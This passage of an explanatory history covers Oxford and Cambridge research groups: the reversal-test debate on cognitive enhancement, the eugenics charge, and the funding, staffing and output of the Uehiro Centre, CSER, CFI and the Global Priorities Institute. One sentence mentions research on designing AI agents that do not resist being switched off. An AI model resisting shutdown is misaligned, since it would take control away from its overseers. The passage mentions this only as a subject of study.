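This shifts the burden of proof but does not show that change is good. Sometimes keeping things as they are is easy to justify. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and clothes, buildings and vehicles would no longer fit. Bostrom and Ord accept that such costs could justify leaving height alone.

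They think the same defence fails for intelligence. Schools might have to rewrite their curricula, but only once, while the benefits would last. It is also hard to argue that evolution has already found the best level, because large brains once needed scarce food and made childbirth more dangerous, and both constraints are now weaker. Uncertainty favours the present level only if the expected losses are greater than the expected gains, and cleverer people might be better at preventing disasters.

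Bostrom and Ord admit that weighing one-off drawbacks against lasting benefits depends on intuition, which may be biased. They therefore added a second thought experiment, the double reversal test. A poison enters the water supply and causes mild brain damage. Scientists have a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for it, and everyone agrees to use it. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so people will become cleverer than they were at the start. Almost nobody would say that more poison should be added to prevent this. Leaving the water alone has the same result as using the therapy in a world that was never poisoned, so enhancement should be good there too.

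The weak point is the question about adding poison. Someone may refuse because poisoning people is wrong, without having any view on whether a more intelligent population would be better. Bostrom and Ord say that although the distinction between acting and allowing may make the two cases morally different, it does not change the expected consequences. They are right, but their evidence about the consequences is the reader's refusal. That refusal could reflect either an objection to poisoning or a judgment about the consequences, so it is poor evidence of either, and a reader could refuse to add the poison and still oppose the therapy.

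Bostrom and Ord note in a footnote that a small range of values is unlikely to contain a peak, but a large range may well contain one. The simple test is therefore least decisive about very large changes to human abilities, which are what most interest transhumanists.

Clarke, who had a post at the Uehiro Centre, argued in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (2016) that opponents can meet the burden of proof in a way that Bostrom and Ord overlooked, and that the reversal test is useful in fewer cases than they thought. Despite FHI's later reputation for ignoring academic habits, Bostrom and Ord's original paper was conventional in form. It appeared in *Ethics*, an established philosophy journal, and they thanked Michael Sandel, one of the opponents of enhancement whom they discuss.

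### The charge of eugenics

Émile Torres, the former longtermist who found Bostrom's 1996 email, argues that this kind of research revives eugenics. In 2024, after FHI closed, the Guardian reported that Torres called its work a "noxious ideology" and "eugenics on steroids". Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* also quoted both phrases. Torres was criticising FHI and longtermism rather than the Uehiro Centre, although FHI and the centre had done much of the enhancement research together.

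The charge combines claims about the arguments, the people who made them and the institutions that housed them. Each needs different evidence.

Early twentieth-century eugenicists wanted to improve the population by controlling who had children, and several governments sterilised people against their will. Defenders of enhancement say they instead want individuals to choose for themselves, without state involvement. Savulescu argued in 2001 that parents have a moral obligation to select the best children they can, even if society gains nothing from it, but he did not think the law should enforce it.

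Critics answer that genetic selection can still give some people power over others when the state is not involved. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that genetic design gives living people unjustified control over those not yet born. Children can later challenge how they were raised, but not the genes chosen for them. A simpler worry about Savulescu's view is that if selection is an obligation, parents who decline have done something wrong, and a society that believed this could put them under heavy pressure without any law.

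Bostrom and Ord respond by applying their test. Parents already influence what their children will be like through their choice of partner, the timing of pregnancy, diet and upbringing. Bostrom and Ord ask those who think more control would be bad whether less would be good. Sandel apparently thinks it would, so they concede that his view may pass the test. Their question does not fully answer Habermas, who objects to the kind of control as well as the amount.

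The distinction between choice and coercion is also a better defence of Savulescu's argument than of the reversal test. Savulescu wrote about what parents owe their own child. Bostrom and Ord ask whether the world would be better if more newborns were healthy or intelligent, which is a question about the population, as it was for the eugenicists. However, they do not propose compulsion, and they allow for moral limits on the means, including respect for individual autonomy. Whether this counts as eugenics depends on whether the word refers to the aim or the methods. The reversal test was not designed to answer the more important question of whether free choices could bring back some of the old harms, such as contempt for people with disabilities.

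The main evidence about the researchers themselves is Bostrom's email, for which he apologised. Oxford later concluded that he did not hold racist views. The email is not evidence about Ord, Savulescu or the other researchers, and an author's motives don't determine whether an argument is sound.

FHI had its own view of enhancement. Sandberg writes that, from the institute's perspective, the present human condition is not "the only or best state of being", although he adds that losing something valuable is a real risk. The Uehiro Centre described its aim as "Socratic, not missionary" and undertook not to promote any particular position as a centre. Its director was a prominent advocate of enhancement, so that promise alone does not establish neutrality, but the centre also gave a place to Clarke, who criticised the best-known argument for enhancement. It is therefore easier to support the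 claim that FHI promoted enhancement than the same claim about the Uehiro Centre, and even at FHI, enhancement had been a minor topic for over a decade when the institute closed.

### From centre to institute

Savulescu left for the National University of Singapore, where he now directs a centre for biomedical ethics. Roger Crisp, an Oxford philosophy professor, succeeded him as director of the Uehiro Centre in 2022. On 1 October 2024, less than six months after FHI closed, the Uehiro Oxford Institute replaced the centre. The foundation's gift funded the change and also supports postdoctoral fellowships, senior appointments and graduate scholarships, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford University launches new institute to tackle contemporary ethical issues* (2024), which does not state the amount.

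The group moved from the Faculty of Philosophy to the Humanities Division, which includes the faculty. Cherwell's *New Oxford ethics institute aims to answer ‘how should we live?’* (2024) explains the move by saying that ethical problems require several disciplines to work together. FHI's staff could have made the same argument about existential risk, and they had tried to move to the physics department without success.

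The Uehiro Oxford Institute is still running under Crisp in 2026. Its *Annual report 2025-26* (2026) covers new staff, new research projects and teaching. The institute offers a master's degree in practical ethics, publishes a journal, advises organisations on ethical problems and is building closer links with the universities of Tokyo and Kyoto. The research questions listed in its *About Us* include pandemics, online manipulation, war, AI and what people today owe to future generations, but not human enhancement.

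Several differences might explain why this group survived and FHI did not, but the evidence for them is uneven:

| Possible difference | Uehiro Centre | FHI | How well documented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady funding | One foundation since 2002 | A changing set of time-limited awards | Well, though not whether Uehiro gave an endowment |
| Teaching | A master's degree and other courses | No duty to teach | Well |
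| Philosophers as staff | Philosophers prominent, but no count | More non-philosophers than philosophers | For FHI only |
| Change of director | Crisp replaced Savulescu | Bostrom led it throughout | Well |

Teaching probably helped the Uehiro Centre most in its relations with the faculty. A master's degree brings in students and fees, and closing the centre would have meant finding someone else to run the course. Savulescu's degrees were not in philosophy, and the new institute plans to hire from several disciplines, so the contrast in staff is less clear than it looks.

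Money alone cannot explain the different outcomes, since FHI closed with much of its largest award unspent. The subject of enhancement cannot explain them either, since the Uehiro Centre pursued it for longer. The move to the Humanities Division shows that Oxford was willing to take a research group out of the Faculty of Philosophy when it wanted to keep the group. Oxford has not explained why it did this for the Uehiro Centre and not for FHI.

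## Cambridge's centres for existential risk and the future of intelligence

In 2011 the philosopher Huw Price shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, and they discussed how little research there was on global catastrophic risk. They brought in Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, whose 2003 book *Our Final Century* had warned of such risks. In 2012 the three founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. They wanted to steer "a small fraction of Cambridge's great intellectual resources", and some of its reputation, towards securing humanity's long-term future, according to CSER's About page.

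The founders wanted somewhat different centres. At an anniversary panel written up by CSER (2021), Tallinn recalled three visions: a centre with strong links to the British government, one that would give the topic more impact in the world, and a place for "hardcore" academic research. The write-up does not link each vision to a founder, but the first was probably Rees's, since he had been president of the Royal Society and had long pressed Cambridge to do more on policy.

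### Three years without researchers

When the founders announced CSER in November 2012, it had no premises or long-term funding. Tallinn thought the field was short of funding, talent and reputation. These shortages reinforced each other, because few academics will risk their careers on a subject without money or standing.

Price turned to Oxford's FHI for help. In January 2013 the two groups asked the European Research Council to fund a five-year programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk". Price, Rees, Bostrom and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta were to lead it, and CSER hoped to use the money to hire a full research team in spring 2014. The bid passed two rounds but failed at the end of the year. The reviewers had ranked it very highly, but the groups had requested a lot of money for a subject that was not a traditional discipline. A bid to Britain's Arts and Humanities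 Research Council that autumn also ranked highly but failed.

In the meantime CSER relied on a seed gift from Tallinn, which paid for lectures, workshops and the writing of grant applications. The gift also paid FHI for part of Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's time, and FHI used the money to hire part-time staff to cover for him. In summer 2013 Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH) became CSER's host unit. CRASSH is outside the faculties, so CSER, unlike FHI, did not have to fit into a single discipline.

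The first large grant came from a private foundation, the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which awarded $2,744,668 for October 2015 to September 2018, or about $915,000 a year (*Managing Extreme Technological Risk*). CSER's first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015, almost three years after the announcement. This is presumably why the University of Cambridge's *Director (Fixed term)* advertisement gives 2015 as the year the university established CSER.

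Templeton later paid for a second project, "A Science of Global Risk", and described the first as its pilot. Its title resembles that of the failed European bid. Tallinn also remained a donor, at least indirectly, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he mostly finances. By June 2022 the fund had given CSER over $200,000, according to *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum.

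CSER's founders had not planned to rely on private money early on. They first tried two public funders, and reviewers at both liked the proposal. The private money also left them free to study subjects other than extinction. Templeton's list of papers from the first project includes a review of methods for estimating the probability of existential catastrophes and a survey of coming advances in bioengineering. It also includes work on how historians use narrative and on whether people who are still deciding what to do can assign a probability to their own choice. Both are ordinary questions in academic philosophy with little obvious bearing on human survival.

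### Leverhulme's ten-year grant

CSER's staff had more success with a proposal about AI. According to Trinity College Cambridge's *Pioneering intelligent futures*, the Leverhulme Trust chose four new centres through an open competition for "bold, disruptive thinking". One was the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), which received £10 million over ten years. Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh had developed the bid at CSER, with help from CRASSH.

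CFI was a separate centre with a wider remit than CSER's work on AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, described its work as centred on the long-term safety of AI but also covering nearer-term problems, such as autonomous weapons. Price became its academic director, with the engineer Zoubin Ghahramani as his deputy. It had three partners, or "spokes", led by Bostrom at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London and Stuart Russell at Berkeley.

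CFI opened in October 2016. It eventually had ten projects, each with an academic leader and most with at least one postdoctoral researcher, according to Price's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*. Some addressed technical questions, such as how to make AI systems reliably follow human values. Others were about democracy or the stories people tell about intelligent machines.

The grant ran for many years but provided only £1 million a year for four universities, about what FHI alone was spending in early 2017. Divided evenly, it would have given each of the ten projects £100,000 a year, enough for one researcher and some expenses. This was workable because the project leaders could be professors who already had permanent jobs.

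With a ten-year grant rather than a three-year one, CFI could also renew a good researcher's contract without first winning another award, and a director could spend the early years on research instead of the next application. Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped the grant would help make the field one where the best people could expect lasting careers. Most of the jobs were still temporary, though, and he wrote at the outset that CFI would try to add longer-lasting funding to the grant.

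Leverhulme's competition was open to ambitious ideas on any subject, so CFI had to persuade people who, unlike a donor such as Tallinn, had no prior commitment to AI safety.

### What CSER produced

CSER grew to a full-time team of fourteen. It produced 24 publications in 2022, according to the Future of Life Institute's record of a grant to the centre, *University of Cambridge* (2023). Some appeared in *Nature*, *Nature Sustainability* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The best known were "Climate Endgame", about catastrophic climate scenarios, and a call to prepare for huge volcanic eruptions.

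Sandberg counted 40 journal papers at FHI between late 2005 and mid-2007, which also comes to about 24 a year, from a much smaller group. The two figures may not count the same things, and neither measures quality. CSER's papers reached prominent scientific journals, which matters for a field that once had trouble being taken seriously. Lalitha Sundaram, a synthetic biologist and one of the first postdoctoral researchers, remembered that in her first week at CSER the press was writing about "supermen saving the world". She worried that people would dismiss the centre as doom-mongering or as Rees's vanity project.

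The climate papers marked a change for CSER, whose researchers had once doubted that they could add much to such a large field. By the 2021 panel they were more confident, partly because of Ellen Quigley's work with large investors and Natalie Jones's work on fossil fuel production. Rees wanted more research on "tail scenarios", outcomes that may be less than 5 per cent likely but could be twenty times worse. If the ordinary outcome does harm *H*, a 5 per cent chance of 20*H* adds 0.05 × 20*H* = *H* to the expected harm. The unlikely outcome then deserves about as much attention as the ordinary one. At 1 per cent it would add only a fifth of *H*, so the argument depends heavily on a probability that nobody knows well.

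Ó hÉigeartaigh instead argued that researchers should ask how climate change might make the world less safe by worsening other dangers. He thought it was a mistake to ask how it could kill everyone. Carla Cremer made a similar objection to FHI's work, and she wrote "Democratising Risk", a disputed critique of the field, with Luke Kemp of CSER. The drawback of this approach is that it sets no clear limit on what the centre studies, because almost any serious global problem makes the world less safe in some way.

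CSER's work on biology shifted in the same way. The 2021 panel thought the field had perhaps focused too much on bioterrorism, since states had run the largest weapons programmes. Sundaram judged it very unlikely at the time that a lone terrorist could kill large numbers of people. She preferred to work with the scientists who develop the technology rather than tell them they were a risk.

CSER's influence on policy is harder to assess. In 2022 it advised the UN Secretary-General, the World Health Organization and the British, American and EU governments, among others, on subjects including pandemics, AI and the nuclear risks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. This shows that officials wanted CSER's advice, but not whether they acted on it.

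Two of the achievements listed on CSER's page came before it had any researchers. It helped organise a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in January 2015. It also co-organised workshops at the Vatican that, by its account, contributed to the Pope's encyclical on the environment, published that June. Both achievements probably owed more to the founders and their contacts than to a research programme. Rees in particular could bring people together before the centre had published much.

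The staff had to decide how to divide their time among the three aims. Ó hÉigeartaigh told the panel that there was a slight trade-off between academic work and influencing policy. Some researchers wanted to be professors, and others wanted to work in government or for charities. He suggested engineering as a model, because engineers respect people who build machines as much as people who publish papers. But universities mostly promote people for their papers, so a researcher on a short contract takes a risk by spending a year advising ministers.

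### A director paid for by a donor

In July 2023 Matthew Connelly, a historian at Columbia University in New York, became director of CSER. Ó hÉigeartaigh had been running the centre as interim director, according to *New CSER Director Prof Matthew Connelly*. The Future of Life Institute gave CSER $1 million, mainly to pay for Connelly's five-year post. According to the charity's grant record, CSER could not have recruited a director, or one of his calibre, without this support.

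Project grants rarely pay for a director. A foundation that funds a study of volcanoes expects to pay for volcano researchers, while a director spends much of the time raising money, managing people and dealing with the university. An established faculty covers that work from its core budget. A donor who pays for a centre's director therefore fills a gap, but is also paying the person who decides what the centre studies and who may well ask the same donor for money again.

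There is no sign that the Future of Life Institute used this position to steer CSER. The institute campaigns largely on AI, yet the new director, Connelly, was not an AI specialist. CSER (2023) introduced him as a scholar of state secrecy and planetary threats who was writing a history of how institutions had predicted the end of the world. He had also written a critical history of the movement to stop the "population explosion", so he was unlikely to accept forecasts of catastrophe uncritically.

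The arrangement failed because Connelly left. By November 2024, sixteen months after he arrived, he had accepted a post as vice dean for AI at Columbia. If CSER had spent the $1 million evenly over five years, about $700,000 would have remained at the end of 2024. Neither the charity nor the university has explained what happened to the rest.

CSER's *Director (Fixed term)* (2024) advertised his successor's job, full-time or part-time, for one year initially rather than five. The year was meant to give the centre time to make a case for a permanent directorship, "conditional on the success" of a new master's degree. The director's duties included fundraising and securing the centre's "longevity" within Cambridge.

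S.M. Amadae, a political scientist who studies nuclear war, started in the post in March 2025, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's page *Sonja Amadae*. She has tenure at the University of Helsinki. Connelly also came from a professorship at another university and later returned there. A post this short suits people who have a permanent job to return to, and would be much riskier for anyone else.

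Amadae was still the director in May 2026, when the university reported her warning of a new nuclear arms race. Its *Articles about 'S.M Amadae'* page calls her the "new Director", fourteen months after she arrived. Cambridge must have extended her original one-year appointment, but has not announced whether the post is now permanent.

### The Institute for Technology and Humanity

In November 2023 Cambridge put CSER and CFI into a new Institute for Technology and Humanity, together with the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, which both develops and studies AI. Stephen Cave of CFI became the institute's first director. CSER's *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge* (2023) describes the institute's aim as bringing together insights from different disciplines.

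The institute belongs to the School of Arts and Humanities, where it ranks alongside the faculties, including the Faculty of Philosophy. CSER and CFI therefore have a host unit that exists mainly to house centres like them, which FHI did not have. Their directors sit on the institute's management board.

The institute is also large enough to run its own administration. It spends about £6 million a year, according to the University of Cambridge's *Institute Manager* (2026) advertisement, and its 2026 staff list, the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People*, has 53 names. The manager handles recruitment, budgets and grants for all three centres, whereas FHI ended up with a fraction of one administrator's time. The institute's spending is substantial for the School, which had a budget of just over £45 million in 2024, but the School has many other units to share the burden.

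The centres' teaching grew quickly. CFI already had a part-time master's course in AI ethics, run with the university's continuing education department, and a nine-month master's degree (MPhil) in the ethics of AI, data and algorithms. CSER planned the first intake of its MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience for October 2025. It described the course as the world's first full-time postgraduate degree in existential risk studies in the University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor* (2024) advertisement. Cambridge has since added a PhD in the same subject, with the first students due in October 2027.

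New staff came with the courses. Six assistant professors joined the institute in time for the 2025–26 academic year, two at each centre. CSER's were Charlotte Hammer, who works on infectious disease, and Alexandru Marcoci, who studies what AI does to democratic institutions. Few of the jobs that the university advertised for CSER or for the institute as a whole were permanent, though:

| Post | Advertised | Length |
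|---|---|---|
| Two assistant professors, CSER | September 2024 | Four years |
| Director, CSER | November 2024 | One year at first |
| Assistant professor, CSER | December 2025 | Money for three years at first |
| Researcher on the use of evidence, CSER | April 2026 | To July 2029 |
| Researcher on environmental risk, CSER | June 2026 | Fixed term |
| Institute manager | June 2026 | Permanent |
| Teaching associate, CSER | July 2026 | Fixed term |

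The only permanent job in the table is an administrator's. That post helps with administration, which was FHI's weak point, but it does not give researchers long-term careers. The table leaves out posts the university filled in other ways, and some of CFI's senior teaching staff may have permanent contracts.

Fixed-term contracts could cause trouble for the PhD. A student who starts in October 2027 will probably finish in 2030 or later, but the four-year contracts for CSER's assistant professors will run out in about 2029, as will the three years of funding for the newest one. Cambridge therefore has to renew these posts or find other supervisors before its first doctoral students finish. It plans to draw on supervisors from across the university.

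### What fees and permanent posts change

Student fees bring in money every year without a grant application, and they are not tied to a research topic. A centre can also survive the loss of any one student, whereas CSER lost a large part of its income whenever a major award ran out.

A course only makes money for the centre if enough students enrol, however. As a hypothetical example, if a course costs £300,000 a year to teach and the centre keeps £10,000 of each student's fee after the university takes its share, the course needs 30 students to break even. With 20 students, the centre would have to find £100,000 a year elsewhere, while 40 would leave it with an extra £100,000, which might pay for a director. This is presumably why Cambridge made the directorship depend on the MPhil. By December 2025 the university was calling the MPhil "popular" in its advertisement *Assistant Professor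 in Global Risk and Resilience (Fixed Term)* (2025), but it gave no student numbers.

Relying on student fees also leaves staff less time for research. CSER expected its first two assistant professors to design the MPhil, do most of the teaching, supervise and examine the students, and help recruit more. They were also expected to publish and to apply for outside grants as lead researcher, so they still had to raise money even though their own salaries may have come from a steadier source than donations.

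Students probably broaden a centre's subject, even if donors to this field tend to narrow its research. CSER named its degree after "global risk and resilience" rather than existential risk, and the PhD's publicity mentions careers in consultancies, charities and government. A course on human extinction alone might attract fewer applicants.

A permanent post makes more difference than fee income. Its holder can publish something a donor dislikes without worrying about the next contract, take on a doctoral student for the full length of the degree, and work on a question that may take ten years. But the university must pay the salary even if the grants stop, so it has good reason to wait until it knows a course can attract students. Permanent posts may follow once fees are coming in, but CSER was still at the fee stage in 2026.

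CSER now also receives public money, through a project called Evidence Exchange. The University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant/Associate in EvEx (Fixed Term)* (2026) advertisement describes the project as a major programme funded by UKRI. Marcoci supervises its post on the use of evidence, which is listed in the table. The project aims to give civil servants and the public better access to research of all kinds, rather than to study existential risk, which two public funders had rejected as a research topic thirteen years earlier.

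Gifts are still part of the plan. The university continues to ask for donations to CSER, to CFI and to the institute.

### After the Leverhulme grant

The Centre for the Future of Intelligence's ten-year grant ended in October 2026, counting from the centre's opening. Some of the money may last longer because most of the researchers started after then. No single award of similar size appears to have replaced the grant.

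Durham University's *International research centre launches to explore impact of AI and algorithms* (2025) announced another ten-year Leverhulme centre, the Centre for Algorithmic Life, led by the geographer Louise Amoore. Its partners are York, Edinburgh, Amsterdam and Duke University in North Carolina. This was a mixed sign for CFI, because the Leverhulme Trust was willing to fund research on the social effects of AI for another decade, but at a new centre with none of CFI's partners.

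*The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, published by the University of Cambridge, lists CFI spokes at Imperial and Berkeley but no longer at Oxford. Bostrom, who directed FHI, led the Oxford spoke, so FHI's closure may explain the change, although the formal partner was the Oxford Martin School, which still exists.

Teaching probably makes up part of the lost income. The part-time master's course took its first students in October 2021, according to Varsity's *University launches UK’s first Master’s degree in responsible use of artificial intelligence*. The course-comparison website Mastersportal lists fees of £26,136 a year for British students and £39,198 for students from abroad. Even if those figures cover the whole two-year course, a yearly intake of twenty British students would bring in about £523,000 a year, roughly half of what Leverhulme provided. CFI would receive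 less, because it shares the course with the continuing education department and has to pay people to teach it.

Research continues on smaller awards. CFI has a new executive director, Rachel Adams, who founded a separate organisation on AI governance. The university is also looking for donors and companies that share CFI's mission to make AI "a force for good", but it has not named the companies it has in mind. An AI developer would have far more at stake in CFI's findings than the Leverhulme Trust did, so the source of new funding could matter as much as the amount.

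## The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, 2018 to 2025

In January 2018, while FHI was still growing, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy began hosting another research group with ties to effective altruism, the Global Priorities Institute (GPI). GPI studied how people can do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Its founding director was the philosopher Hilary Greaves, and its early staff included William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism.

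GPI shared a host, a major funder and for some years an office with FHI. But while FHI's researchers came under less and less pressure to write for journals, GPI hired people to publish in the best ones, and it wanted other academics to take up its questions. This aim was awkward because GPI also favoured projects that "the normal run of academic research" was unlikely to produce, so its researchers had to interest journal editors in subjects the journals had mostly ignored.

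The terms of employment at the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) suited people who wanted academic careers. Its job description, *Senior Research Fellow in Economics*, offered £41,526 to £49,553 a year for four years, with a possible extension and no teaching load. The fellow had to write regularly for top economics journals but needed to spend only half their time on GPI's own topics. Applicants could plan to stay a year or two and then leave for a faculty job elsewhere. GPI's economists were also associate members of Oxford's Department of Economics, so they had colleagues in their own discipline.

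GPI was also "particularly keen" to hire researchers interested in longtermism, though it encouraged others to apply. Longlisted candidates spent 20 minutes answering questions by video about their interest in effective altruism and GPI's field, and the selection committee received the recording.

### Who paid

GPI began with about £4 million. Open Philanthropy gave over £2 million, the financier Luke Ding committed over £1 million and the investor Shamil Chandaria £1 million, according to the University of Oxford's *New Global Priorities Institute opens*. Ding's money "secured" several core posts, including those of Greaves, MacAskill and the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, for a period not given in the announcement.

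Open Philanthropy went on to make five more awards, which brought its total to about $17.6 million:

| Date | Amount | Open Philanthropy's category |
|---|---|---|
| February 2018, with a 2019 supplement | $3,112,969 | Other areas |
| 2020 | $3,298,715 | Other areas |
| June 2021 | $3,333,997 | Other areas |
| August 2022 | $2,296,001 | Global catastrophic risks |
| February 2023 | $2,506,291 | Global catastrophic risks |
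| October 2023 | $3,078,461 | Global catastrophic risks |

The 2018 award was worth £2,410,953 over five years, or about £480,000 a year. Open Philanthropy expected it to pay for three early-career fellows, two operations staff, a larger office, visitors and seminars. The August 2022 award provided about £1 million a year for two years, according to figures in Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute — General Support (2022)*. Two more awards followed within fourteen months.

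Open Philanthropy first treated its grants to GPI as support for effective altruism, but from 2022 it classed them as work on global catastrophic risks. The new category did not require GPI to change its research, so money budgeted for reducing these risks funded philosophers who questioned how valuable it was to reduce them.

Eva Vivalt, the economist who succeeded Greaves as director in 2023, stressed that Open Philanthropy was not GPI's only funder, but she did not say how much the others gave.

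### Paying through a charity

Open Philanthropy funded GPI through the university and through two intermediary charities. The 2018 award went through Americans for Oxford, an American charity that collects donations for the university, and the 2020 award went to the university itself. In February 2023, Open Philanthropy sent £2,065,000 through the Effective Ventures Foundation, a British charity that also handled some of FHI's administrative funding. That October it awarded £2,395,000 in two grants, and it says the money went through both Effective Ventures and the university.

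Effective Ventures, a charity formerly called the Centre for Effective Altruism, ran several of the effective altruism movement's projects and described GPI and FHI as affiliates. When a donor pays such a charity to support a university group, the charity's trustees become responsible for the money and must ensure it serves the charity's own purposes. The charity can keep the money out of the university's accounts by paying bills directly, for example for rent or its own staff. It can also pass the money to the university as a grant, in which case the university's usual rules apply.

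Open Philanthropy has not explained why it used both routes. The most likely reason is that, as with FHI, the charity could cover offices and administration but could not appoint Oxford researchers. Open Philanthropy gave the 2020 money to the university to hire more research fellows. Both 2023 awards were for "operational costs", which fits this explanation, although part of the second went to the university.

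In February 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended $776,271 to the university and the charity for an office that the charity would share with GPI, FHI and a longtermist foundation, according to Longterm Wiki's *University of Oxford — New Office for Effective Altruism Organizations*. A philosophy faculty would have had little reason to rent an office for both university staff and outside charities.

The faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in late 2020, which would have given a funder another reason to avoid the university. But there is no evidence that the freeze applied to GPI.

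The charity had close ties to both the funder and the recipient of these grants. MacAskill, a member of GPI's staff, was a trustee of the charity until September 2023. Nick Beckstead, who had investigated GPI's first grant for Open Philanthropy, was a trustee until August 2023. Both were therefore on the board when the February 2023 award was made through the charity. According to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025), the charity kept a register of conflicts of interest, asked for disclosures at the start of every board meeting, and depended on Open Philanthropy for most of its funding.

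Using a charity also exposed GPI to that charity's problems. FTX's foundation had funded the charity, and the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened an inquiry in December 2022. The February 2023 award went through the charity while it was under investigation. The regulator found in May 2024 that the trustees had met their legal duties, according to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* (2024). The trustees had already decided, in November 2023, to turn all the charity's projects into separate bodies and eventually close it. GPI was an affiliate rather than one of those projects, but the closure would still end this route for donations.

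### Winning over other academics

GPI published research agendas, which were lists of open questions, so that academics elsewhere could work on them. The first appeared in December 2017, before the institute formally opened. In 2019 a reader of the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, asked where to send a reply to one of GPI's papers. The answer, in *Introducing GPI's new research agenda*, was that any medium would do but academic publications were "particularly encouraged".

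GPI also ran a working-paper series, a common practice in economics that lets people read and cite research before a journal accepts it, sometimes years before. Greaves and MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, which argues that the far future should usually decide which of our options is best, circulated from 2019 but did not appear in a book until 2025. The series was also open to researchers outside Oxford, which gave them a reason to write on GPI's subjects.

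The institute held 20 academic workshops. It named its annual lectures after Derek Parfit, the Oxford moral philosopher, and Tony Atkinson, an economist known for his work on inequality. This linked a new field to respected figures in philosophy and economics. The institute's *Call for Applications* invited researchers to spend up to eight weeks in Oxford in the summer of 2019.

GPI's predoctoral programme in economics, announced in January 2019, was probably its most practical way into the discipline. A predoc is a research job that a graduate takes before starting a PhD, and a good reference from one can help with admission to a leading department. GPI lists 14 placements, including two each at Chicago and the London School of Economics and others at Stanford, Berkeley and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It does not report how many of the 14 still work on its questions, or how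 many people took part in the programme, so the success rate is unknown.

Vivalt came to Oxford on leave from the University of Toronto. GPI's economists had mostly done theory, and she proposed more empirical research and an expansion into psychology in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*. She had once compiled estimates of how well popular aid programmes worked, hoping to identify the best, and found that the results varied greatly from place to place. She thought predicting what works would be even harder in subjects with less evidence.

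By the end of 2024, most of the economics and psychology that GPI encouraged was happening at other universities. Vivalt called GPI's own teams in those subjects "stubs" and took this as a sign of success. She argued that the academics interested in any one field will always be scattered because departments want a mix of specialists. GPI also no longer ran its fellowship for PhD students every year, mainly because, she said, it took too much of the researchers' time.

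In November 2024 the Global Priorities Institute (2024) announced separate agendas for philosophy, economics and psychology. A forum user, jackva, objected that decisions about pandemics or nuclear weapons depend much more on institutions and politics than on individual psychology. He would have expected a team that included historians and political scientists, with psychology perhaps 5 to 20 per cent of the work. Lucius Caviola, a psychologist at GPI, replied that social psychology takes institutions into account and that his approach was only one of several to the subject. The objection also applies to the institute as a whole, because building a reputation in three disciplines left it with little expertise in others.

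### What it published

The strategy worked best in philosophy. GPI lists five papers by its staff in *Noûs*, two each in *Ethics* and *The Journal of Philosophy*, and one in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, all leading journals in the field. Some of these papers had co-authors from outside GPI.

In economics, the most prestigious papers came from affiliates, who had their main jobs elsewhere. Maya Eden published in *Econometrica*, and Charles Jones and Antony Millner in the *American Economic Review*. Nobody the list marks as GPI staff appears in either journal, though staff did publish in respected specialist journals, such as the *Journal of Public Economics*. The affiliates might well have written the same papers without GPI, so those papers are weaker evidence of what it achieved.

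Several papers on the list are about whether it is reasonable to stake everything on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. Others cover population size, animal welfare, charitable giving, how policymakers respond to evidence, and whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. Elliott Thornley worked on how to design AI agents that will not resist being switched off, which he treated as a problem in decision theory.

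GPI's staff often disagreed. Greaves and MacAskill defended strong longtermism, while Christian Tarsney examined the objection that nobody can predict the far future well enough to act on it. Gustav Alexandrie, also on the staff, wrote a paper with Eden titled "Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective? Not in Standard Population Models".

David Thorstad, the most persistent critic, argued in *Ethics* that common estimates of the value of preventing extinction rest on mathematical mistakes. In *Philosophical Studies* he argued against the singularity hypothesis, the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become far more intelligent than people.

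### High risk, low reward

Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, challenges the belief of many GPI supporters that reducing the risk of extinction is extraordinarily valuable because that risk is high. His argument starts from a simple model in which every century humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and each century carries the same probability of extinction, *r*.

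1. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is *v* + (1 − *r*)*v* + (1 − *r*)²*v* + …, which adds up to *v*/*r*. At a risk of 20 per cent, that is worth five centuries.
2. A project now cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*.
3. The project is therefore worth *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

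Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century at any starting level of risk, whether 20 per cent or 1 per cent. Even removing the risk completely is worth only one century. That is still a great deal, since a century contains billions of lives, but it is far less than the astronomical figures longtermists often give.

The result is worse for pessimists if the project removes a fixed amount of risk. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth a whole century when the risk is 1 per cent, but only a twentieth of a century when it is 20 per cent. The gain is smaller because people who survive this century will probably not last much longer if every century is that dangerous.

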